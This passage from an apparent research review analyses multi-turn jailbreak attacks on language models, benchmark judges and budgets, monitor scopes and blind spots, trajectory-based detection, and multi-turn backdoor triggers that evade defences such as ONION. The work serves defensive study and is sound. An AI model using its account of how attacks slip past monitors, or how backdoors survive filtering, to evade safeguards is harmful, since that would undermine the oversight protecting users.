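The single prompts averaged 1,096 tokens and the conversations 2,732, but this 60% difference may overstate how much less text the single prompts need to achieve similar results. The count for the conversations includes the model's earlier replies, while the count for the single prompts leaves out the corresponding answers. By the last question, the model may have read nearly as much in both cases.

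Some tactics seemed to need multiple turns. For example, telling the model to continue from a refusal required an earlier refusal. Distracting instructions, however, worked better in a single prompt.

*MultiBreak* appears to contradict these results. With one attempt each, its conversations succeeded more often than single prompts with the same harmful aims. However, a separate program wrote the single prompts from scratch, so the test compares two ways of writing an attack. Only converting one format into the other keeps the material the same, and even then the instructions and layout change.

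### How much of a finished attack is needed?

A multi-turn attack can succeed on a model that took no part in the original conversation. Weng and colleagues copied the histories from their attacks on LLaMA-3.1-8B, including that model's replies, into other models. The attack succeeded 76% of the time on a Mistral model and 70% on GPT-4o mini, even though the step-by-step agreement in those histories came from LLaMA.

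The effective horizon, the replay measure that Wei and colleagues introduced in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, addresses how much of such a history is necessary. Let v(j) be the judge's score at turn j of the original attack, and v(j,k) the score when only the last k user messages up to that turn are sent again in a new conversation. The horizon is

H = the smallest k for which v(j,k) ≥ v(j) − ε

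where ε is the tolerated drop in score. Dividing by the original length gives the effective-horizon ratio, H / j.

In one example, a five-turn conversation ended with the top score of 5. The final message alone scored 4 in a new conversation, and the last two together scored 5. The horizon was therefore two turns, and the ratio was 2/5, or 0.4. Across 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming, a method in which several AI agents plan and revise the conversation, the average ratio was 0.51, or a little over two and a half messages.

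For two-turn attacks, the ratio can only be 0.5, when the final message alone is enough, or 1, when both messages are needed. X-Teaming's average of 0.73 therefore means that 54% of its two-turn successes needed only the final message and were in effect single-turn attacks. For TROJail, an attacker model trained by trial and error, the share was 64%.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the other half of the history is necessary. Suppose earlier messages make no difference, and every replay has the same chance q of reaching the original score, whatever its length. With one replay per length, the shortest successful replay has k messages with probability

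P( H = k ) = q (1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹

If q is 20%, five-turn attacks that succeed at some length have an average ratio of 0.51, the same as the observed value. For two-turn attacks the average is 0.72, which is also very close to what was observed. Chance could therefore produce both averages even if the history had no effect. About a third of the five-turn attacks (0.8⁵) would then fail at every length and have no horizon, so counting those failures would be a good check. Repeating each replay several times, which Wei and colleagues suggest for future work, would be a better one.

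The safer conclusion is that many finished attacks don't need their full history. The deleted turns may still have helped the attacker find the later messages. In the password story, the first two turns might show the attacker that the model readily writes about the guard and will leave the word blank, which the attacker then uses to write the third and fourth messages. Somebody who already has those two messages may be able to start with them.

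A training experiment supports this distinction. TROJail rewards every message in a successful attack equally. Wei and colleagues reduced the reward for messages before the effective horizon, and the resulting attackers did better in all nine combinations of target model and test set. Removing that reward completely made them worse in four of the nine, which suggests that the early messages do contribute to an attack's success.

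Extra history can even make an attack less effective. When an X-Teaming attack had failed after five turns, the researchers returned to its most successful point and allowed five more turns. Continuing with the full history up to that point raised the overall success rate by an average of 10.5 percentage points across six models, while continuing with only a shortened history raised it by 17.4 points. This counts against the idea that more text makes a model easier to attack, although the shortened history had the advantage of having just passed a replay, which used additional queries.

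### What remains after fixing the budget and the judge?

The effect of the number of attempts is easiest to study when conversation length stays the same. In the MT-JailBench benchmark, Zhang and colleagues capped conversations at five turns for all five attacks but varied how often each attack could retry or restart. The larger budget allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target model, while the smaller one allowed ten and no restarts.

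They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that required three judges to agree the attack had succeeded. The table shows the results for 159 harmful requests on GPT-4o. Chain of Attack selects from prepared series of questions, and ActorBreaker builds each conversation around a person or thing connected with the forbidden subject.

| Attack | Generous budget, own judge | Reduced budget, own judge | Generous budget, three judges | Reduced budget, three judges |
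|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo moves from fourth place to first, and foot-in-the-door from third to last. ActorBreaker lost more than half its successes when it could no longer start again with a new person or thing, so much of its original rate reflects the number of attempts. Foot-in-the-door lost few successes to the smaller budget but nearly all of them to the stricter judging. Neither change affected Crescendo much, and its slightly higher rates with fewer exchanges are probably due to chance.

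Repeating the same attack can substitute for a more elaborate plan. Zhang and colleagues compared X-Teaming's way of writing messages, which used a different prepared strategy in each run, with Crescendo's, which kept one strategy and relied on random variation. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming took more runs to catch up. Li and colleagues similarly found that adding starting points to an earlier version of ActorBreaker raised its success rate by smaller and smaller amounts. They suggest that extra starting points mainly improve the chance of finding one that works.

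The fall from 86.8% to 17.6% probably exaggerates how weak foot-in-the-door is. Requiring the judges to agree lowers every rate somewhat, because each judge can miss a real success. Crescendo had an advantage because its own judge was already the strictest of the three. An attack also stops when its own judge reports success, so a lenient judge may have ended foot-in-the-door conversations that could have gone further. The three judges are also the same model, GPT-4o, with different instructions, so their verdicts are not fully independent.

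But the size of the fall is hard to dismiss. The two more lenient judges gave similar results for most attacks, yet on foot-in-the-door, the judge designed for that attack reported more than twice the success rate of the other. Escalation may produce many replies that are close to the forbidden subject but don't quite answer the request, and judges would disagree about those.

### Does the ordering result survive?

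Li and colleagues' first ordering experiment used the same foot-in-the-door method, so the choice of judge matters a great deal. Their judge was GPT-4o with the standard instructions from JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests with its own grading method. Weng and colleagues had also taken their judge from JailbreakBench, and Zhang and colleagues adapted their foot-in-the-door judge from Weng and colleagues' work. The ordering result therefore appears to depend on much the same judge that MT-JailBench calls into question.

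This is uncertain because Li and colleagues also say they scored replies from 1 to 5 and counted 4 or more as a success, whereas the judge in MT-JailBench answers only "safe" or "unsafe". They may have changed the judge's instructions, which could make their judge stricter.

A lenient judge would inflate the success rate for escalation the most. Asking directly and asking repeatedly mostly produce refusals, which are easy to recognise as failures, while escalation produces the doubtful replies. If only one in five foot-in-the-door successes on GPT-4o passed a stricter check, as in MT-JailBench, the rate of 71% would fall to about 14%, below the 18% for repeated asking. The 14% is an illustration rather than an estimate, since the two studies differ in other ways and some successes from repeated asking might also fail a stricter check. But the large gap between escalation and repeated asking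 remains uncertain until somebody applies several judges to the replies from both.

The experiment with prepared questions is less prone to this problem because all three arrangements ended with the same requests, so a lenient judge should raise their success rates by more similar amounts. Its weakness is that the effect of order varied so much between models. Together, the two experiments make it likely that order matters for some models, but they don't show that it explains the success of multi-turn attacks in general.

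### What does "multi-turn" name?

Most of these multi-turn attacks seem to be search procedures, in which the attacker uses each reply to choose the next message. To test how much this helps, Li and colleagues gave three versions of X-Teaming the same seven-turn limit and number of retries. The attack succeeded against GPT-4o 54% of the time with a single fixed plan, 64% with several plans and a simple rule for choosing among them, and 82% when a language model chose based on the whole conversation. The two strongest attacks in MT-JailBench, Crescendo and X-Teaming, also generate each message after receiving the previous reply. Such a search can find a message, or a short series of messages, that works without most of the preceding conversation.

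For other attacks, the term refers to a way of hiding the aim. The clearest example is splitting a task across separate conversations, but there is also some evidence of hiding within a single conversation. Llama Guard 3, a safety filter, let through 66.1% of the conversations that Ha and colleagues tested, compared with 56.6% to 58.5% of the single prompts, depending on which of three formats was used. Ha and colleagues say in their summary that single prompts evade such filters better, but this is true only if the attacker can pick the best of the three formats in each case.

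It is much harder to show that having several turns itself causes an attack to succeed. The planted backdoor that activates at turn nine is one case where it does, because only the number of turns matters. In an ordinary attack, the conversation history can change the model's answer, as it did in Russinovich and colleagues' swear-word experiment. But the innocuous opening message in that experiment might have worked just as well if it had been the first paragraph of a single, longer message.

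An experiment to separate these possibilities would need at least four conditions: an escalating conversation, the same messages in random order, the same material in one message, and a direct request repeated in several new conversations. The model should give the same number of replies in each condition, and several judges should assess all the replies without knowing which condition each came from. The existing studies each cover part of this design, but they use different attacks, limits on attempts and judges, so their results can't simply be combined.

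## Does a defence against one technique work against the others?

Testing whether a defence against one technique also works against others is an imperfect way to tell whether they exploit the same weakness. Repairing a shared weakness should stop all of them, but a defence can also work against techniques that have nothing in common, and it can miss variants of the technique it was built for.

Both problems can arise when a model has to keep the password "heron" secret. A filter that blocks every reply containing the word will stop a direct request, the castle story with the blank and a planted backdoor, because all three produce that word. The filter checks only the reply, so its success doesn't show what the techniques share inside the model. If the developer instead trains the model to refuse stories about castle guards, the model may still fill in the word in a crossword, even if the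 user leads up to it in the same gradual way.

How much a successful transfer counts as evidence depends on the ratio

P( the defence carries over | shared cause ) / P( the defence carries over | separate causes )

Suppose a defence against one technique would also work against the others 90% of the time if they shared a cause. If the defence makes the model refuse more requests of every kind, it might work against the others 60% of the time even if the causes were separate, so this result would be only 1.5 times as likely with a shared cause as with separate ones. If the defence were specific enough to work against the others only 10% of the time when the causes were separate, the result would be 9 times as likely with a shared cause.

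Real defences also have gaps. Circuit breakers stopped nearly all single-turn attacks in one test but fewer than half the Crescendo attacks in another. Gautam and colleagues' consistency training blocked personas only when the biographical facts came before the question.

Some newer tests are designed to separate these possibilities. *THRD* (2026) tests a defence on two multi-turn attacks and a single-turn one, and checks whether the model becomes too cautious. *Conf-Guard* (2026) uses 13 attack strategies and two versions of the target model, one of them instructed to put compliance before safety. That version refuses less by itself, so it is easier to tell how many attacks the added filter blocks.

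### What can a monitor see?

A defence that monitors for attacks can respond only to the text it receives. The table applies the three observation scopes of Li and colleagues to the password.

| What the monitor reads | What it finds in the password example | What can become visible |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | A request to finish a story, and a reply that may contain "heron" | Direct requests, personas assigned in one message, past-tense questions that name a forbidden subject |
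| One conversation | A guard who keeps a secret word "like the model", a blank, and a request to fill it in | Gradual escalation, splitting within a conversation, personas built up over several turns, instructions that take effect later |
| Linked conversations | Five conversations that each ask for one letter | Splitting across conversations, parallel attempts at the same goal, false notes stored in an earlier conversation |

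A wider scope helps only if the monitor also reads the text that contains the attack. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* points out that an instruction hidden in a retrieved document can take over a session without any message from the attacker. A monitor that reads all the user's messages but none of the documents would miss that instruction.

A monitor that reads the whole conversation can still miss some techniques. To catch a wrong running total, it has to redo the sum, and if the total came from a tool, it also needs the tool's data. If a backdoor activates at turn nine, the first eight turns can be ordinary and give the monitor no warning. The monitor may detect the planted behaviour when it appears, but a behaviour as subtle as an overly short reply may not look like an attack.

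Li and colleagues derived the levels from the structure of the attacks and did not test any monitors. Their assignments are also not entirely consistent. They list Crescendo as visible in a whole conversation when they classify it as escalation, but as visible in a single turn when they classify it as strategy refinement. The general argument still seems right for attacks split across conversations, because a defender has to know which conversations belong together to catch them, and that is difficult if the attacker's requests look unrelated.

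A monitor with a wide scope can act before the conversation ends. Li and colleagues suggest updating a risk score after each turn and sending the conversation for review once the score passes a threshold. They recommend judging such monitors by how early they react, how steadily they react, and how many attacks they eventually catch.

### Detection from the path of a conversation

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, tried to predict the outcome of an attack from the path the conversation takes, without judging whether any message is harmful. They converted each message into a list of numbers, treated each list as a point in space, and joined the points in order to form the path. They then measured properties of the path, such as its total length, how directly it runs from start to finish, and how long it keeps moving in the same direction along one dimension. These properties might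 reveal escalation early if it always moves a conversation towards forbidden content in a similar way.

The test of this idea used 7,525 Crescendo attacks, which a program carried out against four open models. Each attack could last up to eight turns, and 69.6% succeeded. Simple classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991 at telling the successful attacks from the failed ones. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5.

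Almost all of this came from the number of turns. An attack stopped as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, whereas failed attacks used all eight. To control for this, Ozmen and Majumdar repeated the test using only the first six turns of conversations that had lasted at least that long, and the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61.

They also estimated how much of the original result was due to length. If a is how far apart length puts the two groups, and b how far apart the shape of the path puts them, both in standard deviations, then under their assumptions

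AUROC = Φ( √( (a² + b²) / 2 ) )

where Φ converts a position on a bell curve into a probability. An AUROC of 0.991 means that a² + b² is about 11.2. At equal length a is 0, and an AUROC of 0.70 then gives a b² of about 0.55. Length therefore accounts for about 95% of the total.

This estimate combines two different sets of attacks. Judging by the published totals, the six-turn set contains nearly all the failures but only about one in eight of the successes, because most successful attacks ended sooner. The remaining signal therefore comes from attacks that took unusually long to succeed, and it may differ in quicker ones.

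The more serious limitation is that the data contain no ordinary conversations. The classifiers learned to tell successful attacks from failed ones, which doesn't show that they can tell attacks from harmless use. Ozmen and Majumdar's conclusion that a monitor could use this signal to flag jailbreaks in progress therefore goes beyond their evidence. They compare their method with Llama Guard 4, a safety filter that did no better than chance when it read only the first four turns. But that filter is built to recognise harmful content, not to predict which attacks will succeed later.

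All the attacks also used Crescendo. Ozmen and Majumdar propose testing transfer to other attacks next, since each strategy might leave a different path. For example, a persona assigned in one message leaves hardly any path to measure.

### Lists of techniques and recombined skills

Another approach is to tell a detector which techniques exist. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's messages from 91 successful dialogues in their student contest and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. They left out attacks on the system prompt's rules and secrets, where the user's intent is harder to judge. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of the attempts without their taxonomy of techniques and 78.0% when its instructions included it. With the taxonomy, it recognised 13 attempts it had previously missed and missed two it had previously recognised, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

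However, every dialogue in the test was an attack, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The taxonomy may have helped GPT-5 recognise techniques, or may just have made the model more suspicious. Running the same comparison on harmless dialogues would help separate the two effects. The taxonomy also draws partly on the same contest, so the result doesn't show how well it works for techniques it doesn't include.

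*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) proposes that new jailbreaks are mostly recombinations of skills from older ones. Its method extracts these skills from 32 papers on attacks and trains a model on varied combinations of them instead of on complete attacks. The paper reports that the trained model was better at resisting attacks that were not in its training data, including multi-turn ones, and still rarely refused harmless requests.

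This result is some of the better evidence that attackers build techniques from reusable parts, because training on old attacks should help much less if new ones needed entirely new parts. The parts could still exploit separate weaknesses, since a model that learns to resist role-play and unusual encodings one at a time may also resist a combination of the two. The result doesn't extend to planted backdoors, because a trigger such as reaching turn nine is a private rule that no collection of published jailbreak skills would contain.

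A defence can also work against several techniques because it interferes with something the attackers share. *D-Judge* (2026) rewrites the model's replies, keeping their meaning, so that the judge an attacking program uses to measure its progress gives misleading results. In a test with five multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo and foot-in-the-door, X-Teaming was the hardest to stop, and 17.0% of its attempts still succeeded.

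The defence transferred well across the five attacks, but we learn little from this about the model's weaknesses, because the defence targets the attacker's software. The test also gave all five attacks the same system for choosing their next step from the judge's scores, so they shared the component that the defence disrupts. The defence would presumably do much less against a fixed script, which uses no scores, or against a person who reads the replies.

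Other defences against multi-turn attacks work on the model's internal states or on the conversation as a whole. *TRACE* (2026) describes one that maps the people and things mentioned across several turns, and another that uses control theory to filter out drift towards unsafe subjects. *MultiBreak* tested two existing defences on its collection of attacks and found that neither brought the attacks' success rate close to zero on any model.

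### False alarms in ordinary long conversations

Harmless conversations can look like attacks. A parent might spend four turns writing a castle story with a child, then ask the model to fill in a missing word. A student's questions about chemistry normally become more specific as the student learns. A monitor that reacts only to gradual progress would flag both.

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem when attacks are rare. If a is the share of conversations that are attacks, d the share of attacks a monitor catches and f the share of ordinary conversations it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged conversations that are really attacks is

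a·d / ( a·d + (1 − a)·f )

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and the monitor catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations. Then only about 8% of the flagged conversations are attacks.

A monitor that checks the conversation after every turn is more likely to raise a false alarm in a longer conversation. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, a harmless conversation of 50 turns would have about a 39% chance of at least one. The real figure would probably be lower, because successive checks read mostly the same text.

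The PsychoPass classifiers made many mistakes even when classifying attacks. Their predictions that an attack would succeed were right 29% to 32% of the time, compared with 22% for random guesses. Based on these figures, the best classifier wrongly flagged about 40% of the failed attacks. It is unknown how often it would flag ordinary conversations.

A better test needs harmless conversations that resemble attacks. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) assembles 8,182 safe conversations and 5,856 jailbreaks from seven categories, including personas and coded language. Some of the safe ones were generated to become more complex, change subject or run long, as attacks often do. This should make it harder for a detector to rely on length alone. But the safe conversations and the jailbreaks come largely from different collections,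 so a detector could still learn to tell the collections apart by their style.

### One filter against several kinds of backdoor

Three research groups tried the same defence against backdoors with different triggers, which gives an unusually direct test of whether a defence transfers. The defence, ONION, uses a small language model to find and remove words that look out of place in a message. The table compares how often the backdoors worked with and without ONION.

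| Trigger | Models | Success without ONION | Success with ONION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rare strings of letters in different messages | Mistral-7B | 96% to 99% | 1% to 2% |
| Two names in different messages | Mistral-7B | 85% to 98% | 50% to 55% |
| Turn nine or later | Four models | 96% to 99% | 95% to 100% |
| The word "dormant" in an earlier reply | Four models | 84% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

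The results in the first two rows come from Tong and colleagues. The backdoor needs both triggers, so ONION only has to remove one. Rare strings are easy to spot, but names look more natural and often stay in. On Llama 3, ONION was less reliable even with rare strings, and 7% to 71% of the attacks still worked. Some of those successes probably weren't due to the triggers, because some of these models often gave the planted refusal without any triggers.

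In the turn-number backdoor, no word in the messages is the trigger, so ONION has nothing to remove. Lu and colleagues also tried translating the messages into another language and back, which made as little difference. Zhang, Guan and colleagues describe a similar problem with "dormant", because the defences they tried look for something odd in the input.

The attack still worked 71% to 100% of the time against the four defences in their study. The lowest figure, for translation on a DeepSeek model, seems to represent 22 of 31 conversations, so some of the smaller differences between defences may be due to chance. They did not test a filter on the final reply, which could in principle block openly harmful answers whatever the trigger was, but would not remove the backdoor.

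Changing the model also had limited success. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the turn-number backdoor still worked 71% to 97% of the time after further training on clean data, and 87% to 99% of the time after they stored the weights less precisely. Pruning, which removes some of the weights, reduced the backdoor's success rate from 96% to 52% on the one model where they could try it. But that model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test also fell from 46% to 35% (random guessing would score 25%).

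The one defence that largely disabled the backdoor put the conversation into an unfamiliar chat format, without the markers the model uses to count turns. Changing only the names of the speakers did little, because other markers remained. Changing the whole format also lowered the model's score on the knowledge test by 45.9%, and a clean model's score by 47.4%. The backdoor depends on information that the model also needs for ordinary work, so removing that information harms the model too much to be a practical defence.

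Distributed triggers have a more promising defence. Some older methods measure how much each word affects the output and remove the most influential one. Tong and colleagues found that one of these, called BKI, barely helped, since neither trigger does much without the other. They instead changed how the model chooses the words of its reply. For each possible next word x, their method starts from the score

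log p(final, x) − log p(middle, x)

where p(final, x) is the probability the last layer gives the word, and p(middle, x) is the probability from an earlier layer. The earlier layer is the one among the last eight whose prediction differs most from the final one. Subtracting its prediction penalises words that it already strongly favours, which Tong and colleagues expect to include the start of the planted reply. The correction is strongest at the beginning and then fades, on the theory that a reply that starts normally will usually continue normally.

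With this method, the backdoor worked 0.35% to 31.5% of the time, depending on the model, the triggers and the amount of poisoned data. Without any defence, it worked 63% to nearly 100% of the time. The quality of ordinary replies fell slightly. The method adds little computation, because the model computes the earlier layer's state anyway.

However, the planted behaviour in these tests was refusing harmless requests. A method that steers a model away from refusing might also weaken refusals that the developer wants, so it needs testing on harmful requests. It also needs testing on backdoors that produce harmful answers, and on triggers such as a turn number or a word in an earlier reply. ONION's results show that success against one kind of trigger does not reliably predict success against another.

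### Which combinations have researchers tested?

The table below shows the results for each defence against the five groups of techniques. It includes some defences from earlier work on personas, past-tense requests and corrupted reasoning. "Untested" means that the studies cited in that row report no test of that combination. Most defences have results for only one group, so there is very little evidence on whether a defence that works against one group also works against the others.

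| Defence | Escalation and splitting | Triggers | Corrupted steps | Time frames | Personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation path (Ozmen and Majumdar) | Weak signal for Crescendo; splitting untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| GPT-5 with a taxonomy (Giarrusso and colleagues) | In a mixed set with 78.0% detected | Untested | Not reported separately | Untested | In the same mixed set |
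| Misleading the attacker's judge (*D-Judge*) | At most 17.0% of attacks still worked; splitting across conversations untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Circuit breakers | 54.2% of Crescendo attacks still worked; splitting untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Not reported separately |
| Activation capping | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Harmful replies fell by nearly 60% |
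| Training on past-tense refusals | Untested | Untested | Untested | Success fell from 74% to 24% or 0%, depending on the amount of training | Untested |
| Telling the model to think again | Untested | Untested | Accuracy recovered to about half its normal level at best | Untested | Untested |
| Removing odd words (ONION) | Untested | Worked on rare strings, partly on names, and failed on turn numbers and words in replies | Untested | Untested | Untested |
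| Correcting the choice of words (Tong and colleagues) | Untested | 0.35% to 31.5% of distributed attacks still worked; other triggers untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Changing the chat format (Lu and colleagues) | Untested | Turn-number attacks fell below 5%, with a large loss of ability; other triggers untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
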